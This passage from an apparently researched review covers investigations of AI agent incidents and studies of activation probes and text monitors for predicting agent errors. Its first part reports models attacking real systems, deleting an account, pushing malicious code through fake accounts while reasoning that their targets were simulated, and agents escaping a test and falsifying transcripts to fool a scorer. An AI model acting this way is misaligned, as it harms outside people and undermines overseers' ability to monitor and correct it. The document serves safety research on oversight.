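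This comparison sounds like a useful control, but it may have been too small. If it covered only the remaining 15 of the 225 answers, and the true rate was 4.8% in both groups, the chance of finding no cases among them would be

(1 − 0.048)¹⁵ ≈ 48%

Finding none would then be weak evidence that the signal is specific to answers in which the model continued.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to find the hidden data in its intended target, it discovered a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the company was real, so there is no need to ask whether it secretly knew the internet was real. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account.

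When the researchers asked the model whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes in 75% of cases, which suggested that it thought it had permission. But when they then asked who had authorised it and whether this covered a real company's system, it always answered that it had no permission. To test which belief mattered, they edited the transcript at the point just before the attack and reran the model.

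| What the researchers added | Runs with any action against the company | Runs with scans, changes or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, while evidence that access was forbidden had a large one. The most convincing explanation of the four incidents is that the model assumed it had permission, and Anthropic reached this explanation without reporting any internal readings of Opus 4.7. Internal readings could still help explain why the model made that assumption, which it questioned in only 1.5% of reruns.

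The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because of another configuration error. After further attempts to reach the target, it broke into an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic discovered this case later and gave it only a preliminary assessment, based on the transcript and follow-up questions. The transcript shows seven later attempts to give up, which explain much of how the model came to break into the outside system.

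### Looking for the cause in training

None of this explains why Mythos 5 reasoned in a more biased way than newer Claude models. Anthropic searched the training data but found no single cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its environment was simulated. It was right, but it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The behaviour became less common during training, so training apparently wasn't rewarding it consistently.

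Anthropic's decision to leave one kind of training out of the released Mythos 5 looks more important. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks that had been made impossible and earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more useful, and now calls that choice a mistake.

In a later experiment, its researchers resumed training from a point partway through Mythos 5's training, this time with more exercises on appropriate limits. They scored the resulting model for biased reasoning on 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the partly trained model they started from. The experiment shows that training of this kind reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the missing exercises caused the incident. The evidence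 came from training records and retraining, and internal readings contributed nothing to it, unlike in the case of the language fault.

### The UK test

In July 2026, a similar incident occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

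In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then used fake accounts to press for approval. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Some versions of the challenge were also badly designed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions in those versions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution.

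Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a belief that these were not real people explained the attack. When a task grows too long for a model to process at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited one such summary to add evidence that the developer was real and had no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly about the developer.

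After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30%). Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people.

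The stated belief that the developer was simulated therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used motivated reasoning. It often inferred from an instruction file for AI coding assistants that the developer must be an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas random errors should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested.

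Another, less sinister explanation for the gap between answers and actions is that a question about harm makes a model consider harm, which it may not have done while working. The models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Internal readings might show whether a model represented the developer as a real person when it acted. The UK diagnosis relied instead on written reasoning, questions and reruns, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning.

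They also ran 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for the newer Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement. But UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised they were being tested. This possibility came up much more often in their written reasoning than in that of Mythos 5, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. Researchers could investigate the disagreement directly by suppressing the newer models' suspicion internally, as in the blackmail experiment. If the attacks returned, recognition of the test would probably account for some of the improvement.

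### When investigators have only transcripts

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. UK AISI also shared its transcripts with METR for a separate review. METR had already investigated another incident that July, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

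*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for that investigation and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR's findings show why investigators might want evidence besides transcripts. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and researched ways to falsify or delete them. METR found successful but small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

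Henry searched the 91 pages of METR's report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. He argues that the incident therefore provides little evidence about whether reading the agents' internals would have worked, since nobody appears to have tried it. The main model was a research model that the investigators couldn't query, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer could either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model from an edited transcript or record its activations afterwards.

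## Can internal signals predict an agent's mistakes?

Anthropic's researchers studied the activations of Mythos 5 after the attack, when they already knew what had gone wrong. A monitor that runs alongside an agent has to raise an alarm without that knowledge. How hard this is depends on what the alarm is for. Suppose an agent is booking a trip. If it has already entered the wrong date, the monitor only has to detect the error, but if it is about to do so, the monitor has to predict the error from earlier activations. The operator may also want to know within the first few steps whether the whole booking will fail, to stop the run and save the cost.

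Researchers worked on all three tasks in 2026, mostly with linear probes on models with downloadable weights. Their probes detected errors the researchers had planted very well, but were much worse at predicting which errors would lead to a wrong result. In coding work, early forecasts of failure reflected little more than the task's difficulty.

### Errors with and without an internal trace

A probe can flag an error only if the activations differ from those of a correct step. They may differ because the model has the right information but doesn't use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) produced such errors with a memory test. The prompt might state that KEY1 is "apple", continue with hundreds of tokens of filler, state that KEY2 is "banana", add more filler and then ask for KEY1. In a harder version, one key received several values in turn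 and the model had to give the first. The answer always came from a set of about 50 words.

The researchers trained a linear probe to recover the right word from the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in cases where the model named a wrong word from the list.

| Test | Length of filler | Right word recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 tokens | 74% |
| Two keys | 512 tokens | 39% |
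| One key with several values | 256 tokens | 35% |
| One key with several values | 512 tokens | 12% |

Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time, so the model's internal states often still contained the right word when it wrote the wrong one. But the researchers had picked out the errors beforehand, and a warning system would have the harder task of finding them itself. The right word also became readable late in the model's computation. In the setting with the 74% result, a probe on the middle layer recovered it only 8% of the time, which leaves little time for a warning.

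Repeating the correct pairing was a simpler remedy for these errors. When Karim and colleagues did so every 128 tokens, accuracy on the two-key test with 1,024 tokens of filler rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. If an agent keeps losing track of an order number, repeating the number may help more than adding a monitor.

If a model makes a mistake because it never learned a fact, no probe can recover that fact. The activations may still show that the model lacks it, as with the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a model that learned a wrong date from its training text probably represents that date much as it represents a correct one, in which case a probe could not detect the error.

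Other errors are visible in the text the model writes. In an experiment from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), in 103 of 227 attempts, the model Qwen3.6-35B repeated a booking it had already made. In 58 of those 103, it had first written that the step was done and that it would not book again. According to the paper, these counts overstate how common the failure would be in other set-ups. A monitor could catch this failure by comparing what the agent wrote with what it did next.

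### Noticing an error already made

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models' internal states reflect an error in their own earlier work. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems that took two to four steps. In some versions, they replaced the model's answer to one step with a wrong number, such as one ten times too large or off by one, and carried the error through any later steps in the prompt. They ran the problems on small Qwen and Llama models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and trained linear probes to tell the altered versions from the originals.

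At the best layer, the probes scored an AUROC above 0.98 on every model. Keeping whole problems out of the training data changed the score by at most 0.003. A probe trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth still scored above 0.91, so it hadn't just learned to recognize one kind of wrong number.

The models' outputs predicted mistakes much less well. The best signal based on the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens it could write scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models how confident they were, the models almost always gave the lowest or highest value, and their error rate was about the same for both.

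The researchers then tested, on altered problems only, whether the probe gave higher scores when the planted error led to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. A probe that detects whether a text contains an error gives every altered problem a high score, so the score can't separate errors that lead to a wrong answer from harmless ones.

This is good evidence that detecting an error and predicting its consequences are different tasks, but weaker evidence that activations contain no information about the consequences. The researchers reused the probe they had trained for detection and didn't train another to predict failure. Also, without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23 to 31% of these problems even when nobody had planted an error, so there were few right answers that an error could have changed.

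Goel and colleagues also tried to use the alarm to repair answers. When they had the model redo the step before the alarm, the probe flagged 32 to 39% of cases instead of nearly all of them, but the model's answers did not improve. It worked slightly better to have the model write several continuations and keep the one with the lowest error score. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four answers and spoiled none, but four is too few to establish that the method is safe.

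*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how to train a linear probe to find the step that caused a run to fail. The researcher saves the activation on the last token of every step, labels one step in each transcript as the cause of the failure, and trains the probe on these labels. On a new transcript, the step with the highest score is the suspected cause. Because the method always picks a step, it can help to explain a known failure but can't determine whether a run has failed.

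### Which errors can a model correct?

An alarm is more useful if the model can then fix the error. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered each question and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed the model its answer, asked whether the answer was right, and let it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

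When asked to judge its own answers, the model accepted 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers trained a probe on the activation at the line break right after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones the model would later reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the model's stated confidence. The probe predicts the model's own verdict, so a monitor built on it would also miss the wrong answers that the model accepts.

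The model replaced 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Nothing in its outputs predicted which new answers were right. Stated confidence scored 0.52 and a combination of several output signals scored 0.48, both close to chance. The probe did better, at 0.61, but would still be wrong very often.

When the researchers planted wrong answers that the model hadn't given, the probe's score for predicting successful corrections rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. They suggest the score rose because the model changed far more of the planted answers, which gave the probe more varied examples. Another reason may be that a model can often correctly answer a question for which someone else supplied a wrong answer, whereas its own errors mostly come from questions it is less able to answer. With planted errors, the probe may therefore only have to detect whether the model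 can answer the question correctly.

An agent can encounter errors that resemble planted ones, such as a wrong number in a tool result, and it can also make wrong decisions of its own. The 0.61 is the more relevant figure for the agent's own mistakes, although Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.77 on its own answers in the same study. Goel and colleagues' very high scores also come from planted errors, and a model may show less sign of a mismatch when it made the error itself.

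Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information, which most probe studies do not. They blanked out the answer so that the model could no longer judge it, then restored the original activation at the line break. This recovered about 74% of the model's ability to detect errors. Removing only the activation at the line break had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

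### Forecasting an error before it happens

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) summarises several attempts from 2025 to predict whether a model's final answer would be correct. Zhang and colleagues and Afzal and colleagues could decode the outcome partway through the model's written reasoning, and David tracked how the signal became clearer as the reasoning went on. Cencerrado and colleagues predicted accuracy from activations on the question alone, before the model had written anything. Their probe must be picking up something about the question, such as how hard it is for the model, rather than a slip in the reasoning.

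Silva and colleagues applied the approach to real coding work. They recorded 22,714 runs in which two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, tried to fix problems in existing software. After each edit, they checked whether the code parsed, whether it passed all its tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the edit broke something that used to work. They then trained linear probes to predict these results from the models' activations.

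The best probes for predicting whether the current code passed all its tests reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen and 0.73 on Laguna. Probes trained on one set of software tasks and tested on another still scored between 0.63 and 0.78. A monitor using such probes could warn that an edit is probably wrong before anyone runs the tests.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the state of the code several steps later. On Laguna, the probes' AUROC for predicting whether the code would pass all the tests fell as they predicted further ahead.

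| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The researchers interpret this as the model anticipating edits up to about 25 steps ahead. The evidence is weaker than it looks because each version of the code keeps its label until the next edit. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code was probably often unchanged 25 steps later. A probe could also score above chance by recognising easy tasks, which would explain why forecasts made 50 steps ahead still beat chance. To isolate anticipation, the researchers would need to test only cases where an edit changes the result, and compare several attempts at the same task.

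### Forecasting the failure of a whole task

An agent that is certain to fail can use thousands of tokens before anyone finds out. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tried to stop such runs early. They used two simulated environments. In TextCraft, an agent makes items from recipes, and in WebShop, it looks for a product that meets a customer's requirements. Three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, made 800 runs in each environment. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe predicted the risk of failure from an activation and stopped the run if the risk was too high.

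The researchers set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could continue. Stopping runs that didn't meet the thresholds saved 25 to 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. They also built a monitor from easily computed signals such as word probabilities, run length and error messages. In the first round, this monitor was barely better than chance, while the probes were already as good as it ever became.

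These savings are useful, but they don't show that the probe detected anything going wrong in a particular run. It may only have recognised that the task was hard. The researchers used different tasks for training and testing, which prevents a probe from memorising individual tasks but not from learning what hard ones look like.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It starts with two real software tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easier one nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a monitor ignores what the agent does and gives every run of the easy task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9.

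To calculate AUROC, we compare each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run belongs to the hard task and the successful run to the easy one, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In one pair it is the other way round, and the monitor is wrong. The remaining 18 pairs come from the same task and are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is

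(81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90

This looks like an excellent monitor, yet within either task it can't tell a good run from a bad one. In general,

overall AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same model. In the example w is 0.18. In the collections of runs that the researchers studied, it was less than 0.001, so the overall figure revealed almost nothing about whether a monitor could pick out failing runs of the same task.

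To measure that ability, they used Silva and colleagues' recordings, which include ten attempts by each model at each of 500 tasks. They trained linear probes on activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. For Laguna, they had enough data to show that a true value above about 0.55 is unlikely, though a weaker signal remains possible.

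The probes themselves worked. When the researchers added the outcome to the activations as a check, the probes detected it every time. From the real activations, they could also identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on and how long the run had been going. For Laguna, a simple monitor that used only the length of the run so far had an overall AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the probe's, but it was also at chance within tasks.

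Other kinds of monitor had the same problem. The researchers rebuilt one that uses the pattern of an agent's actions and reproduced its published overall score of about 0.80 on finished runs, but after one turn its score within tasks was 0.507. They also found that some of its earlier success came from measuring at a fraction of the run, such as 25%. Locating that point requires knowing the run's total length, so measuring there reveals information that isn't available during the run. When they measured after a fixed number of turns instead, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

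These results don't entirely overturn those of Ruan and colleagues. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't test TextCraft or WebShop, and their data suggest that weaker agents fail more predictably. Across 17 models on another set of tasks, a monitor that read the agent's behaviour scored 0.83 within tasks on the weakest model but below 0.5 on the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues used very small models, so their probes may have detected some runs going wrong. Until someone compares repeated attempts at the same TextCraft and WebShop tasks, an equally good explanation is that the probes recognised hard tasks.

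The distinction also affects how an operator should use a forecast. In a simulation based on the recorded Qwen runs, an agent with a budget of 2 million tokens solved 162 tasks when it used them on the tasks with the best prospects, and 53 when it took the tasks in turn. By contrast, stopping runs early on Laguna increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The monitors tested early in a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

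Forecasts improve as a run goes on. For a group of Llama models, a monitor of the agent's behaviour scored 0.51 after one turn and 0.60 after ten when comparing attempts at the same task. This is a real signal, but by then the agent has already used some of the tokens the monitor was supposed to save.

### Cheaper alternatives

Reading activations is worthwhile only if it adds something to signals that cost less. The table compares AUROC scores from studies that tested both.

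| What the monitor had to predict | Activations | Cheaper signal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone had planted an arithmetic error (Goel and colleagues) | above 0.98 | 0.57–0.69, word probabilities |
| Whether the model would reject its own wrong answer (Kumaran and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.74, stated confidence |
| Whether a replaced answer would be right (Kumaran and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.52, stated confidence |
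| Whether Laguna would fail, comparing attempts at one task (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.50, length of the run |

Activations have the largest advantage when the monitor only has to detect something about the text so far or predict the model's own judgement, and little or no advantage when it has to predict what will actually happen. Signals that are easy to obtain can also work quite well on ordinary factual questions. On the trivia questions, Gemma's word probabilities distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, and its stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.74.

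Another alternative is a classifier that reads only the text. Mao, Wen and colleagues built one in November 2026 (*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*). They were training shopping agents in a simulation of WebShop, in which a language model generated the web pages. The simulation sometimes reported success when the same actions would have failed in the real WebShop program, so they needed a quick way to decide which runs to check.

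Their classifier counts words and pairs of words in the transcript and combines the counts in a weighted sum, much as a linear probe combines the numbers in an activation. It learned from 13,248 runs with known outcomes. On 512 runs of tasks it hadn't seen, its predictions of whether the actions would succeed were right 82.2% of the time. About half of the runs it learned from had succeeded, so this is probably much better than guessing. It processed 128 runs in less than a fifth of a second on one ordinary processor core. A language model with 4.2 billion parameters, trained for the same job, reached 90 to 91% accuracy.

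The 82% isn't directly comparable with the results for early forecasts, because the classifier reads the whole run. Its accuracy also combines results from different tasks, so part of it may again come from recognising hard ones. Mao and colleagues didn't test a probe on the same runs. Even so, a probe on finished runs should have to beat this result.

The classifier didn't carry over to other environments. On household tasks in a simulation called ALFWorld, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures was 49.9%, no better than guessing. Its overall accuracy of 87.5% is misleading because successes and failures were very unequal in number.

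### From AUROC to false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and makes an error in 50 of them. A monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other steps:

true alarms = 50 × 0.80 = 40

false alarms = 950 × 0.10 = 95

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (30%) flag real errors, and the monitor misses 10 other errors. Checking every alarm, with about 70% of the checks wasted, may be acceptable before a bank transfer but not before every line of code.

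False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor has a false alarm rate f at each step, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 correct steps is

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

| False alarm rate per step | False alarms in 950 correct steps | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of a false alarm in 50 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 30% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 81% | 39% |
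| 0.1% | about 1 | 98% | 5% |

The third column assumes that the monitor still catches 80% of errors at the lower false-alarm rates, which would require a much better detector. If any alarm stops the agent, a false-alarm rate of 10% per step would end nearly every 50-step task that was going well. To keep wrongful stops to 5% of such tasks, the rate has to be about 0.1% per step.

In practice, false alarms are not independent, since a monitor that flags one step of a run will often flag the next. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two checks that each let 98% of good runs continue. If both checks stop the same runs, 98% survive, but if they stop different ones, only 96% do. The formula therefore overestimates how many good runs will be stopped when alarms cluster. Operators can instead measure how many complete runs a monitor would wrongly stop.

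Showing that a monitor rarely stops successful runs takes a lot of data. If it stops none of n successful test runs, an operator can claim with 95% confidence only that it lets at least 0.05^(1/n) of successful runs continue. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a 99% guarantee requires about 299 successful test runs, and more if the monitor wrongly stops any of them.

The example monitor is also better than most that researchers have built for forecasting. If the scores for errors and for correct steps both follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of errors at a 10% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. Under the same assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.83, the best result for judging a coding agent's current code, would catch about 26 of the 50 errors while raising 95 false alarms, and one with an AUROC of 0.61 would catch about 9 with the same number of false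 alarms.

Acting on a monitor's alarms can also do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor predicted failures well in recorded runs, but letting it intervene made the agent less successful because the interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

### Erratic failures

Forecasting works best if failures follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far they do. A model might fail a task the same way every time, or it might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next for no apparent reason. The researchers split the error on each task into these two parts:

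error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. For coding tasks, each software test was scored 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose the code passes one test in 7 of 10 attempts. The average result is 0.7, so bias² is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the total error is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. Incoherence is 0.21/0.30 = 70%. A test that the code fails every time has an incoherence of zero.

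The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same task, although they succeeded about as often. Larger Qwen models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones.

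If failures are erratic, they can be forecast only so early. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts at a task, and the outcome depends on a random choice of wording at step 30. At step 5, the successful and failing runs may be identical. If so, no reading of the activations could distinguish them, although a monitor could still estimate that the agent fails this task 30% of the time. That would fit the results on coding agents, where a task's difficulty was easy to predict but the outcome of a single attempt was hard to predict early on.

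A monitor might still notice an erratic error soon after it happens, since a failure that varies between attempts can leave a clear trace within a single attempt. Many such failures can also be reduced without predicting them. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made errors less incoherent. Repeating a task doesn't help with an error that the model makes every time, but such an error is easier to find by testing the agent before it is used.

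The researchers expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure only partly supports this, because it shows how much results vary, not whether they serve a purpose. If Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of attempts at one scenario, 40% of the error would count as variance, even if the model had pursued the same goal every time it delivered the code. Conversely, an error that a model makes on every attempt may come from a missing fact rather than a goal.

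### Evidence on Claude

The probe results above come from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Laguna models, whose weights anyone can download. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 only through its outputs. The largest model in these probe studies has 35 billion parameters. If stronger agents do fail less predictably, the probes' success rates may be lower for Claude.

Examples reported by Anthropic's researchers suggest that Claude's activations might help predict its mistakes. In one, the J-lens showed "ERROR" when the model detected faulty code. In another, it showed "fake" just before Opus 4.6 inserted a bug, and that reading could have served as a warning. But a few examples don't show how many errors such words would catch, or how often they appear when nothing is wrong.

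By a rough count, an alarm based on NLA descriptions of something real would have missed 190 of the 234 actions in the Mythos 5 incident for which the model had written that its environment was simulated. The alarm's false alarm rate is unknown.

A proper test would have one Claude model attempt the same tasks many times, with the probe and its threshold fixed beforehand. Researchers could then compare failed and successful attempts at each task, and check whether adding the probe improves the predictions of a monitor that reads only the transcript.

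## When are internal readings worth using alongside a model's words?

A company that runs an agent already has a record of what the agent wrote and did. Reading the agent's activations as well is worthwhile if it costs less than a careful reading of the text, covers things the text leaves out, or catches problems more reliably.

### What a reading costs

The tools differ enormously in cost. Take a model whose activations are 5,120 numbers long and which uses 23 billion weights to process each token. These are the dimensions of Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI, for which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor. Each weight takes roughly one multiplication per token, and so does each number in a probe. If we assume a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the J-lens takes

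5,120² + 150,000 × 5,120 ≈ 0.8 billion multiplications

to read one activation, because it multiplies the activation by its own table and then by W. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, and each of those takes 23 billion.

| Tool | Multiplications to read one token | Compared with the model's own work on that token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,120 | 1/4,500,000 |
| The monitor for Beam | 350,000 | 1/66,000 |
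| J-lens at one layer | 0.8 billion | 1/29 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a million features | 5 billion | about 1/4 |
| A second model of the same size, reading the text once | 23 billion | 1 |
| NLA at one layer | 11.5 trillion | 500 |

These figures are only a rough guide to price. Chips generate tokens less efficiently than they read them, so an NLA is even more expensive than the table shows. A text monitor can be a smaller model, but if it rereads the conversation after every step, it processes the same text many times. Attribution graphs don't fit in the table because most of what they require is an expert's time.

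A probe also takes this little compute only while the model is running, when the activations already exist. To probe an old transcript whose activations nobody saved, researchers have to run it through the model again. This matters for large investigations. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, notes that Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. If each were 2,000 tokens long, they would total nearly a trillion tokens. Describing every token with an NLA would mean generating about 500 trillion tokens, so an NLA makes sense only for the few tokens that a method using less compute has picked out.

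### Probes at Google and OpenAI

Google uses probes to look for people seeking Gemini's help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research behind them. The probes in the study read activations from the user's prompt, not the model's reply.

Harmful cyberattack requests are hard to detect because they can look much like a security engineer's ordinary work. Long prompts add to the difficulty, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers looked for designs that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long harmful prompts. The design they selected, which averages scores over ten tokens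 at a time and keeps the highest average, missed 3%.

The researchers combined the results on nine test sets into one error rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because almost all of Gemini's users are harmless.

| Monitor | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
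| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 3.71% |
| Linear probe with averaging | 6.18% |

The selected probe was about as accurate as the better text monitors and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. None of the monitors was robust against people trying to evade it.

Using a probe and a text monitor together worked best. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the prompt to a language model when the score is in between. If q is the share of prompts passed on, then

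average cost = cost of probe + q × cost of language model

With q below 10%, the combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain in accuracy might be due to chance, but the saving is far too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI monitors its own agents in a similar order. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer, followed by a model that reviews what the agent did, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has also held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

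### A probe and a text monitor on the same conversations

The Gemini study covers single decisions about a user's prompt. An agent's work is longer, and the monitor has to find the harmful part. Alfano and colleagues divided thousands of agent conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. Their monitor for Beam keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score at each token also reflects what came before. They compared it with Kimi K3, an open Chinese model that read each passage and the text before it. They set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate dataset.

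| | Probe on Beam's activations | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe was much better at locating harmful passages but only slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any. Part of its lead on passages comes from flagging more passages overall, harmful or not. When Alfano and colleagues compared the two at equal false alarm rates, up to 10%, the probe still scored 0.88 against 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing.

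Kimi K3 did better in two other tests. Among 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole while the probe could raise an alarm at any token. On single requests that weren't part of an agent's work, text monitors were more accurate when false alarms had to be rare. So a company that wants to review suspicious conversations afterwards has little reason to prefer the probe, apart from its lower cost.

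The probe is more useful for stopping an agent partway through a task, but it can still be late. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful passage in 1,865 (66%) and after it in 795 (28%). It raised no alarm in the other 168.

The probe also slows the model down more than its number of multiplications suggests, because the software holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users on four chips, Beam's output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per chip was then about 20% lower than with four chips and no probe.

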